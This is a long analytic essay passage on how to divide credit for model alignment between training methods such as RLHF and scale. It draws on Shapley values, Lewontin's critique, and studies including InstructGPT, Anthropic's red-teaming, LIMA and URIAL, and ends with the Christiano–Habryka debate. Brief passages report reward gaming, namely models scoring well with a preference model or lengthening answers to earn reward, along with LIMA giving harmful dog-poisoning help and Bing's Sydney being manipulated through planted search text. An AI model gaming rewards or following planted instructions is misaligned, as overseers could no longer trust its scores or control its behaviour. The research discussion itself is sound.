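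One fix is to group the causes first. The Owen value, as *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it, divides the gain between groups by the Shapley rule and then divides each group's share among its members. With data and compute in one group, the method gets 32.5 again, and data and compute get 13.75 each. But someone still has to choose the groups, and human preference data could go with the method, because alignment researchers designed its collection, or with scale, because it is more training data. A "percent of credit" therefore depends on the rule and the list of causes as well as the four scores, and it means little without both the rule and the list.

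### Whether interacting causes have shares at all

Some philosophers and scientists would say it is a mistake to look for a better rule at all. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic case in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man only makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to divide the credit by comparing the amount of mortar with the number of bricks. Lewontin thought it was also absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

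In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that physicists can determine whether a particle accelerates more because of gravity or because of electricity, since one law gives the gravitational force and another gives the electrical force. No comparable law gives the method's share of the large model's score of 80, and the only way to learn what the method did is to see what happens without it.

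Scientists often get around this by asking about variation instead. For example, they can estimate how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic differences, even though they can't say how much of one person's height is genetic. The standard technique is analysis of variance. Lewontin objected that this quietly replaces the original question with a different one, whose answer depends on which population they study.

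The invented scores show how large this effect can be. Suppose an analyst collects many models, each with one of the four scores, and developers use the method equally often on small and large models.

| Models in the collection | Variance due to method | Variance due to scale | Variance due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half large, half with the method | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| 90% large, half with the method | 85% | 11% | 4% |
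| Half large, 90% with the method | 17% | 78% | 5% |

The method works the same way in every row. It appears unimportant in the last row because nearly every developer uses it, so it explains few of the differences between models. The more widely developers adopt a good alignment method, the less credit it gets from this kind of analysis. The interaction also looks minor in every row, even though it makes up 35 of the 60 points.

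Variance shares are also a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. In the first row, making every model large would remove all of the variation in scale, yet the total variance would rise from 530 to 625, because the method makes more difference among large models. Lewontin was mainly criticizing the belief that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. If that were true, he wrote, inherited metabolic disorders would be incurable. Northcott, a philosopher who extended this critique, also argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring the strength of causes. Petrova and Burden's finding that capability accounts for about half of the variation in alignment between models likewise doesn't show how much alignment could improve through better training.

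Lewontin thought scientists should study the norm of reaction, a table of outcomes for every combination of genes and environment. The table of four scores is a small norm of reaction for alignment. The Shapley and variance calculations use only those scores and the analyst's choices.

### What a decision needs

I think Lewontin is right about shares, but this matters less for decisions than it seems to.

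To decide whether to add or remove one cause, a developer only needs to know its effect at a given level of the other, which the table shows. A developer that already has the large model would lose 50 points by dropping the method. One whose model has to stay small enough to run on a phone would gain 15 points from the method. A developer that already uses the method would gain 45 points from scale. The figure of 32.5 isn't needed for any of these decisions, because no available action has that effect.

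The same reasoning works for judging a past agenda, as long as the alternative it is compared with is explicit. If competition would have produced the large model anyway, the agenda's counterfactual impact is 50 points. If other researchers would have supplied the method anyway, the impact of scaling up is 45 points. Both figures can be correct, and they don't need to sum to 60 because each is measured against a different account of what would otherwise have happened.

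Shares that sum to the total are useful for dividing a fixed amount, such as prize money. The Shapley value is then a reasonable convention, provided the parties agree on the list of causes beforehand.

### The closest measured case: pre-training

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of method and scale in pre-training, the stage that produces a base model. Here, "method" means better training algorithms, and the result is usually how well the model predicts text.

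Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ its number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training text and $Y$ the year of publication, counted from a reference year $Y_0$. The other letters are constants the researchers estimate. The equation has no direct measure of algorithms, so if a later model does better than an earlier one with the same $N$ and $D$, the researchers count the difference as algorithmic progress.

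They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They then used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of models, and credited 60–95% to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. The range is wide partly because the answer depends on which two models one compares:

| Earlier model | Later model | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM, a refined recurrent network (2016) | 59% | 41% |
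| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Ho and colleagues warn that algorithmic improvements and scaling tended to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. They also assume in their equation that a year of algorithmic progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In the invented example, this would mean that the method is as useful on the small model as on the large one.

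In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small models with old and new algorithms. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale.

In their 2026 revision, they extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023 and get a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Two innovations that depend on scale account for most of it. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training text, contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and on that measure the two innovations make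 up 88% of the total.

This 88% is a share of the algorithmic gain itself, so it does not conflict with the 5–40% that Ho and colleagues credit to algorithms. It means that most of the algorithmic gain depended on scale. Much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may have been developers using a few ideas at ever larger scale.

The extrapolation is long, from experiments of at most about 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations to budgets of about 10<sup>22</sup>. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves anchored to measured performance. The two innovations still made up most of the gain, so that conclusion is more robust than the total. Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 estimate, gives the scale-dependence argument "quite a bit of weight" in Epoch AI's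 *The least understood driver of AI progress* but doesn't consider it conclusive. He also thinks better data may account for much of what his paper attributed to algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues also found a real case in which the combined credits exceed the total gain, as with the 95 points of credit for a 60-point gain. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured the efficiency lost each time. Multiplying these losses by each other and by the gain from replacing the LSTM predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T, so swapping out one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributed.

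A more direct experiment seemed to find less interaction. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variance in test scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

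That conclusion is stronger than the 88% supports. In the invented example, adding a method effect to a scale effect explains 86% of the variance when all four models are equally common, even though more than half of the gain comes from the interaction between the two. Patel and Han's figures also look different in units of compute, where the two factors multiply to about 44 but their estimate for both improvements together, a factor of 1.57 per year for six years, comes to about 15.

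Lewontin's point about populations also applies to real data. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models and found that training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores on a broad knowledge test, and about 45% among major developers' models. When they instead broke down the score of the best recent model, scale accounted for 88%. The same paper could therefore be cited to give scale either a small or a large share of the credit.

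Scale may also affect which methods exist. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because developers were scaling up. With little compute, they would have had no reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. If the invented method had a similar history, it would not exist without scale, so the score would be 20 instead of 35, and removing scale would remove all 60 points. Christiano recalls that most follow-up research to RLHF only started working on later models, which suggests that something similar may have happened in alignment.

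### What carries over to alignment

The estimate that 60–95% of progress came from scale concerns text prediction, so it does not apply to arguments about RLHF, which concern behaviour. Ho and colleagues excluded post-training, and Gundlach and colleagues say their efficiency measure misses innovations such as instruction fine-tuning and constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles.

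The warning about small experiments still applies. A team that tested the invented method only on the small model would report a gain of 15 points and might abandon it, although it would add 50 on the large one. A small test can also overstate a method's value if the method works on weak models but fails on strong ones, so researchers need to test alignment methods near the scale at which developers will use them.

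Removing one method at a time can also hide how much the methods contribute, if they do the same job. Suppose models deceive users in 20% of conversations, either of two methods alone cuts this to 5%, and both together cut it to 4%. Removing either one raises the rate by only one percentage point, so a developer could conclude that neither matters much, even though together they lower it by 16 points. Developers now apply many overlapping kinds of safety training, so this is a realistic problem. They can avoid it by testing different combinations of the methods, including none of them.

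Filling in the four scores should take much less compute for many alignment methods than it did for pre-training algorithms. Testing a new pre-training algorithm requires training a new base model, but a team can often test a post-training method by using an existing base model with and without it.

They also lack the common unit that makes the pre-training studies possible. In pre-training, researchers can express the gain from a better algorithm as the extra compute that would have produced it. This doesn't work for a behaviour that gets worse with scale. In Canale's experiments, larger models were more sycophantic before correction, so no amount of extra scale of that kind would have matched the effect of the training that fixed the sycophancy.

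Shares of credit are especially misleading in such cases. If the large plain model in the invented example scored 5 instead of 30, scale alone would lower the score by 15 points, but with the method in place it would still raise the score by 45. The Shapley value of scale would then be (−15 + 45) / 2 = 15 points, a quarter of the credit. Someone who saw only that share might expect a larger model to be somewhat safer even without the method, but scaling up without it would lower the score from 20 to 5.

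## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the larger models it was applied to

RLHF is several years older than the chatbots that made it famous. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. In mid-2017 they also tried the idea on a language model. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that this LSTM prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, after the transformer arrived, and released ChatGPT in late 2022.

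RLHF looked unpromising on the language models of 2017, but five years later it was part of the best-known AI product. We'd expect this if RLHF needed a capable model to work. But one abandoned prototype is weak evidence, because the team might have got further with more effort. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers applied RLHF to models of several sizes and compared each with a copy trained without it.

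### A small model that beat a large one

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from OpenAI's GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked outputs from the models, and the researchers used the rankings for RLHF, which produced the InstructGPT models.

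The contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On this test, training on human feedback improved the outputs more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But the comparison leaves out the small model without this training and the large model with it, so it can't show whether the training adds more to a large model than to a small one. The small model also had some help from a larger one, because InstructGPT models of every size were trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

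At 175 billion parameters, the size of the advantage depended on the comparator. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

| InstructGPT 175B against | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B with only the user's prompt | 85% |
| GPT-3 175B with a prompt that included examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 175B trained to imitate human answers, without reinforcement learning | 73% |

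The prompt in the second row came from a competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts. Using it cut InstructGPT's advantage from nearly six wins for every loss to about two and a half. The 71% and 73% come from separate comparisons, and the contractors generally ranked the imitation model above the prompted one, so the two-point difference means little.

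The third row is the closest to the comparator preferred by Christiano, a co-author of the paper, which is the next-best method. The imitation model lost almost three comparisons in four, which doesn't sound like working "nearly as well", his later verdict on imitation, but a win rate measures how often people preferred an answer, not by how much. The comparison also favoured RLHF, because InstructGPT was trained on all the human answers used for the imitation model, plus rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Spending the money for those rankings on more written answers might have closed some of the gap.

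RLHF also took little computing compared with pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Training the largest model to imitate answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6% of the pre-training figure. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that further spending on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. This is good evidence about how additional money should have been spent in 2022, but it doesn't mean that RLHF deserves most of the credit for InstructGPT. The reinforcement learning was so productive because OpenAI had already used far more computing to pre-train the model.

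The gains were uneven across other tests. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, though the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and far more when told to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3. RLHF mainly made the model better at following users' requests, including requests for something bad.

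### Attacks on models of three sizes

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, came closer to filling in the whole table, and they measured resistance to misuse rather than helpfulness. Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers try to make its models say harmful things, in 38,961 attacks. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

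- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant
- the same model with 14 example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless
- rejection sampling, in which the prompted model wrote 16 responses and a preference model (another name for a reward model) picked the two least harmful
- RLHF, which trained the model to score well with the same kind of preference model.

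According to the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. This result looks like an interaction between method and scale.

But the crowdworkers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any of the four types. The trend appears only in the kind of score that RLHF had trained the models to maximise, so the larger models may partly have become better at scoring well with the preference model. The crowdworkers' ratings could also be too noisy to show a real trend. When three reviewers judged a sample of the same conversations, they and the crowdworkers agreed only weakly about which attacks had succeeded (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An interaction between RLHF and model size is therefore plausible, but the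 experiment doesn't establish it.

Rejection sampling made the models hardest to attack at every size, though often because they gave evasive answers. At 52 billion parameters, it scored the same as RLHF on harmlessness. Both methods learn from human preferences, but rejection sampling doesn't retrain the language model. RLHF at that size therefore deserves considerable credit for improving on the plain model, but it was no more harmless than rejection sampling. It does need much less compute to run, because the model writes one response instead of 16.

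The prompt of 14 example conversations made no clear difference when people attacked the model. In Anthropic's earlier work, the same prompt had reduced toxicity on fixed test questions, especially in the largest models. A method can therefore do well on fixed questions and fail when people adapt their attacks to the model.

### Two things called scale

Anthropic matched the size of each preference model to the size of the language model. The 52-billion-parameter RLHF model was therefore both larger and trained with a larger preference model, and either difference could have produced the trend. The data may also have helped the larger models, since all the comparisons used to train the preference models came from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model.

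Other researchers have varied the size of the language model while keeping the reward model fixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that larger language models started with better scores but gained less from the same reward model. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) describes a similar pattern at much larger sizes. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the language model grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

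*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training with the largest reward model gave the best scores on a chat benchmark. With the smallest, the language model tended to earn its reward by writing longer answers.

Together, these experiments suggest that RLHF helps a larger language model less unless the reward model improves as well. Anthropic's trend might then owe more to better reward models than to more capable language models. However, rejection sampling also used larger reward models at larger sizes and showed no trend, which counts against this explanation. It was already the hardest type to attack, though, so it may have had little room to improve. None of the three later studies measured resistance to attack, where the results could differ.

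It is also unclear whether a larger reward model counts as scale or as part of RLHF. A larger one needs more computing power, but reward models exist only because alignment researchers wanted a network that predicts human preferences. Anyone using Shapley values to divide the credit would have to decide this first, and the decision would change the shares.

### Feedback that only the largest models could use

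The dependence on scale is much clearer for a related method. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) replaced rankings with written comments. A person writes what is wrong with an output, the model drafts several revisions, and the researchers train on the one that best matches the comment. The method only works if the model can understand the comment.

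To test that, they asked models to remove up to three specified words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive words, and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the correct sentence.

| Approximate size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Only the largest models could use the feedback often enough to make the method worth trying. At that size, InstructGPT did no better than plain GPT-3, so RLHF was no substitute for scale on this task. The jump in performance with model size may look sharper than it was because answers were scored by exact match. A model that removed two of the three words it was told to remove got the same score as one that ignored the instruction.

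The method worked well on a real task when applied to a model with 175 billion parameters. Scheurer and colleagues wrote comments on only 100 summaries and trained GPT-3 on the revised versions. People then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 19% for plain GPT-3, 35% for InstructGPT and 44% for a GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries. The gain from 44% to 51% is the best measure of what the comments added, but with only 100 test posts it is within the margin of error. InstructGPT wrote both the first drafts and the revisions, so RLHF also contributed to the final score.

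This method would have looked almost useless on a 1-billion-parameter model. It deserves credit for its results on the large model, but nobody could have shown that it worked until that model existed.

### How much was already in the base model

Some researchers have gone further and concluded from the success of small amounts of post-training that it adds almost nothing. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people.

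"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes training LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

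The 65% result can't show how supervised examples compare with RLHF, because the two models had different base models. In a better comparison, people preferred LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples. This supports the claim that a few good examples can beat many mediocre ones, but it leaves open what RLHF would have added to LIMA.

Some of LIMA's abilities seemed to need very few training examples to appear. Its original training data contained no multi-turn conversations. When the researchers added 30, the share of excellent replies in such conversations rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are unlikely to have taught the model how conversation works.

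LIMA did less well on safety. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested a drug and began to explain how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response. The training set contained only 13 examples of refusing harmful requests. More might have helped, but we can't tell from this experiment how many would be needed.

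### Alignment by prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further by working without changing the base model's weights. To see how tuning changes a model's choices, they first checked how highly the base model ranked each token (a word or word fragment) that the tuned version of Llama 2 wrote, given the same preceding text. That token was the base model's first choice 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. Most of the larger changes were in stylistic words such as "However" or in words that begin a refusal.

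Counting tokens can make tuning look less important than it is. If a user asks for help with a crime, the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry" may decide the rest of the response, but it changes only one token. The method then tests what the base model would say next, given text the tuned model has already written. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most near the start of a response, where such a choice would happen.

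Their method, URIAL, puts a list of instructions and three example answers before the user's question. They used AI judges to score the results from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, they tested the plain model, URIAL and Meta's own tuned version at two sizes, so the results contain the four scores that are usually missing:

| | Helpfulness, 7B | Helpfulness, 70B | Safety, 7B | Safety, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
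| Base model with a simple template | 3.05 | 3.70 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.72 | 4.29 | 4.96 |
| Meta's tuning, including RLHF | 4.10 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Scale and method both raised helpfulness. Meta's tuning added 1.05 points to the small model's score and 0.80 to the large one's, so scale and tuning together added slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, although the large model had less room to improve because its scores were close to the maximum of 5. On safety, a tenfold increase in size alone left the base model as unsafe as before, while either a prompt or tuning fixed most of the problem. The prompt matched Meta's tuning on safety only when used with the larger model.

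These results count strongly against the idea that larger models of that generation were becoming safe by themselves, and also count against the idea that only RLHF could make them safe. But the safety scores come from 200 fixed questions, and Anthropic's longer prompt had also worked on fixed questions before it failed against live attackers.

URIAL is also weak evidence of what would have happened without alignment research. Lin and colleagues adapted the instructions from those Meta had written for its tuned model, and modelled the example answers on how ChatGPT and GPT-4 respond. Years of work on human feedback had already shown what people like in an assistant. The experiment shows that developers could transfer much of that knowledge to a base model with little effort once they had it.

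### Replies and retests

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10. URIAL scored close to the tuned versions of Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, two of the three base models in the original study. It scored much lower than the tuned versions of the third, Llama 2 7B, and of several newer or stronger models. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, while the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.99. Much of the gap came from the second turn, which URIAL's examples don't cover. With two-turn examples, one Llama model's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

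Part of URIAL's apparent success came from its settings for choosing each next token, which always take the most likely one and discourage repetition. With these settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn. Adding URIAL's examples raised the score only to 7.00. The base model was better at following instructions than people had assumed, but neither training nor clever examples had much to do with it.

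The same data also show roughly what happens between model generations when the adaptation method stays the same, which bears more directly on how much credit belongs to alignment research and how much to more capable models. The scores are from the first turn, so the missing two-turn examples matter less.

| Model | Base model with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 |
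| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 |

The newer base model was barely better with the same prompt, but 1.59 points better with Meta's own post-training. This suggests that much of the visible gain came from better post-training, or from a base model that could benefit more from it. URIAL may also be too weak to bring out what the newer base model had learned. MT-Bench mostly measures helpfulness and tracks capability closely, so these results aren't evidence about safety.

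*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that models learned the right format from about 100 examples, but their accuracy on maths and multi-step questions kept rising with thousands more. Larger models improved faster with the same additional data. Scale and method therefore seem to reinforce each other in this kind of training, unlike in the RLHF experiments with a fixed reward model.

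They also found a serious problem with preference votes. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of test problems and the maths-trained copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained copy 0.24%, because it was rewarding a chatty style. This should make us more cautious about the LIMA comparisons, and to some extent about InstructGPT's win rates, although human contractors judged those and most of their prompts weren't maths.

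In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the effect of tuning they could reproduce by changing only a model's final layer, which turns its internal activity into words. The changed model matched the tuned one on safety and toxicity tests, but not on maths or TruthfulQA. The safe behaviour that people most associate with alignment was therefore easier to add than mathematical ability or truthfulness.

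The most precise version of the hypothesis comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how short a computer program could be and still make a given model do a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program that can use them. A program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a short program is enough to reach the required score, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the model.

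Short programs were often enough to raise a model's accuracy. The Olmo3 32B base model started at under 30% on school maths problems, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised its accuracy to 72.2%. The best result the researchers could get from the base version of SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a program of around 6 gigabytes. After the developers' post-training, which raised SmolLM3's accuracy further, programs longer than about a kilobyte gave almost no additional improvement. The post-training data included examples for this test, which probably explains part of the change.

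Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes good performance reachable and post-training makes it easy to reach. This seems right, and it answers some of the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that performance keeps improving with more data, which is compatible with a short program achieving a fairly high score. But the three main tasks Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested were maths, translation and following instructions, so their results can't show how much information it takes to make a model honest or resistant to attack.

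Even if making a model safe takes only a few kilobytes of post-training, this wouldn't settle who deserves credit, because the length of a program doesn't measure the work of finding it. A lock's combination is only a few digits long but can take a long time to discover. If those kilobytes make the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one, the people who worked out what to put in them made a large contribution compared with a history in which nobody did. The superficial alignment hypothesis makes it more likely that someone else would have found a similar method, because there are probably many short programs that work, but showing that someone would have done so requires historical evidence.

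### What made ChatGPT succeed

The most detailed argument about that history is in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF was "the only substantial difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He was the critic who had objected that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built an RLHF pipeline. Unusually, the person in the dispute who had worked on RLHF wanted less credit for it, because the credit came with responsibility for speeding up AI.

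Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, made it easy for anyone to try, and released it when few people realised how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues.

OpenAI's releases don't separate these explanations cleanly. From what participants in the thread pieced together, several things changed at each step:

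| Step | What changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 | A new base model (GPT-3.5), and supervised training on outputs that people had rated highly |
| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning against a reward model, and possibly different training data |
| text-davinci-003 to ChatGPT | Training for dialogue, a free chat interface, and possibly a longer memory |

Christiano relied on the second step, where he had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement. A participant who used the models most days agreed that the big change came with text-davinci-002. Another found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was better at dialogue from its release, but that comparison spans the last two rows of the table.

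The second step shows roughly what reinforcement learning added, but people's ratings had already shaped text-davinci-002. If the agenda is learning from human feedback in general, both models benefited from it, so the difference between them understates what the agenda contributed. Participants disagreed about whether supervised training on highly rated outputs was a kind of RLHF. Anthropic's result for rejection sampling raises the same question, since selecting outputs by human preferences helped a lot there without any reinforcement learning.

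LIMA appeared a few months later and is some evidence for Christiano's view. Its model, trained only on good examples, did well against text-davinci-003, the RLHF model in the table. But the two had different base models, and LIMA was weakest when users tried to make it misbehave, which was Habryka's main concern about chatbots.

### The evidence from Sydney

In February 2023 Habryka thought he had found a natural experiment in Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and was giving users hostile and bizarre replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it with supervised learning instead of RLHF. Habryka argued that the next-best method had therefore produced a system too unreliable to sell, while RLHF had produced the fastest-growing consumer product in history.

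If both guesses were right, this would be strong evidence for RLHF. But Microsoft may also have done the supervised training badly. One participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, which neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA did, although both lacked RLHF. A comparison between good RLHF and poor supervised learning can't show what good supervised learning would have achieved. Bing also searched the web, and users planted text in its search results to manipulate it, a kind of attack that ChatGPT didn't face at the time.

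Habryka accepted that data quality was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training and no RLHF. This would have been a better test than Sydney's launch, because it would have given supervised training a second chance.

Christiano and Habryka could both be partly right. One participant in the exchange guessed that RLHF improves a model's typical answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones, which may matter most to a company worried about its reputation. If so, Christiano's evidence about ordinary tasks and Habryka's evidence about abuse concerned different effects. Anthropic's red-teaming experiment can't confirm this guess, because it included no model trained only to imitate good answers.

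### The ten-billion-dollar estimate

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to around $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano at first thought the figure was unreasonable. He listed other influences on investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, the surprising effectiveness of transformers and Google's decisions about scaling. He argued that if each were credited as generously, the total would far exceed the actual investment.

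Counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total, as they did for the invented method and scale, though Christiano was right to look for a check on the total. He later made a related point that supports Habryka. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each raise or lower it by $10 billion, because their squares add up: 100 × 10² = 100².

Much of what looked like a dispute about facts disappeared when Habryka and Christiano defined the quantity. Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano was then probably happy to accept an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks. Their estimates ended up within a factor of about eight, which is fairly close for numbers this speculative.

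These figures are for ChatGPT, so RLHF's share also depends on what OpenAI would have released without it. RLHF accounts for almost none of the $10 billion if a supervised version would have been nearly as popular, but for a large part of it if that version would have behaved like Sydney.

### Doing it sooner

Christiano thought that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He said his group's work was valuable because it was done earlier, so that people could start on the next problem, and because it steered developers towards a cleaner method than the improvised alternatives. He suggested correcting the investment estimate in a similar way, by asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, rather than how many it had created.

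This position is coherent, but it implies that better-behaved models were a benefit only until others would have caught up. A lasting benefit requires that someone used the head start to make progress on harder problems. Christiano argued that early RLHF helped with this, but most follow-up methods succeeded late, which reduces the value of having started early.

If others would have developed RLHF soon anyway, the work on it produced both less safety benefit and less commercial acceleration. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF work to him inconsistently, by saying that it would probably not have happened without them and also that the lack of it wasn't holding back commercial products. Christiano largely avoided this inconsistency by treating both the benefit and the acceleration as changes in timing. He guessed that all of his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI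 had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

By the end, the two men differed mainly over their comparators:

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without RLHF | A much less reliable and less successful chatbot | A similar chatbot, trained on good dialogues |
| RLHF without the original researchers | Not something to count on, since no independent lab had done it | The same thing or something equally good, once it mattered commercially |
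| Main effect of the work | More investment and a faster race | An earlier start on harder alignment problems |

A developer could settle most of the first row by taking one base model, spending the same amount on human data for a supervised version and an RLHF version, and putting both behind the same chat interface, with some users trying to make them misbehave. Ouyang and colleagues ran part of this comparison in 2022, but they used ordinary prompts and gave the RLHF model more human data. To find out what the interface contributed, OpenAI could have offered text-davinci-002 in the same free chat window.

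The second row is harder because nobody can rerun history. Habryka said he would be more convinced by RLHF teams at organisations without close ties to Christiano or his colleagues. Such teams would be good evidence only if they had started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Labs that took up RLHF later already knew that OpenAI had built a hugely successful product with it, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would have done otherwise.

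## Why models of 2025 and 2026 score better on alignment tests

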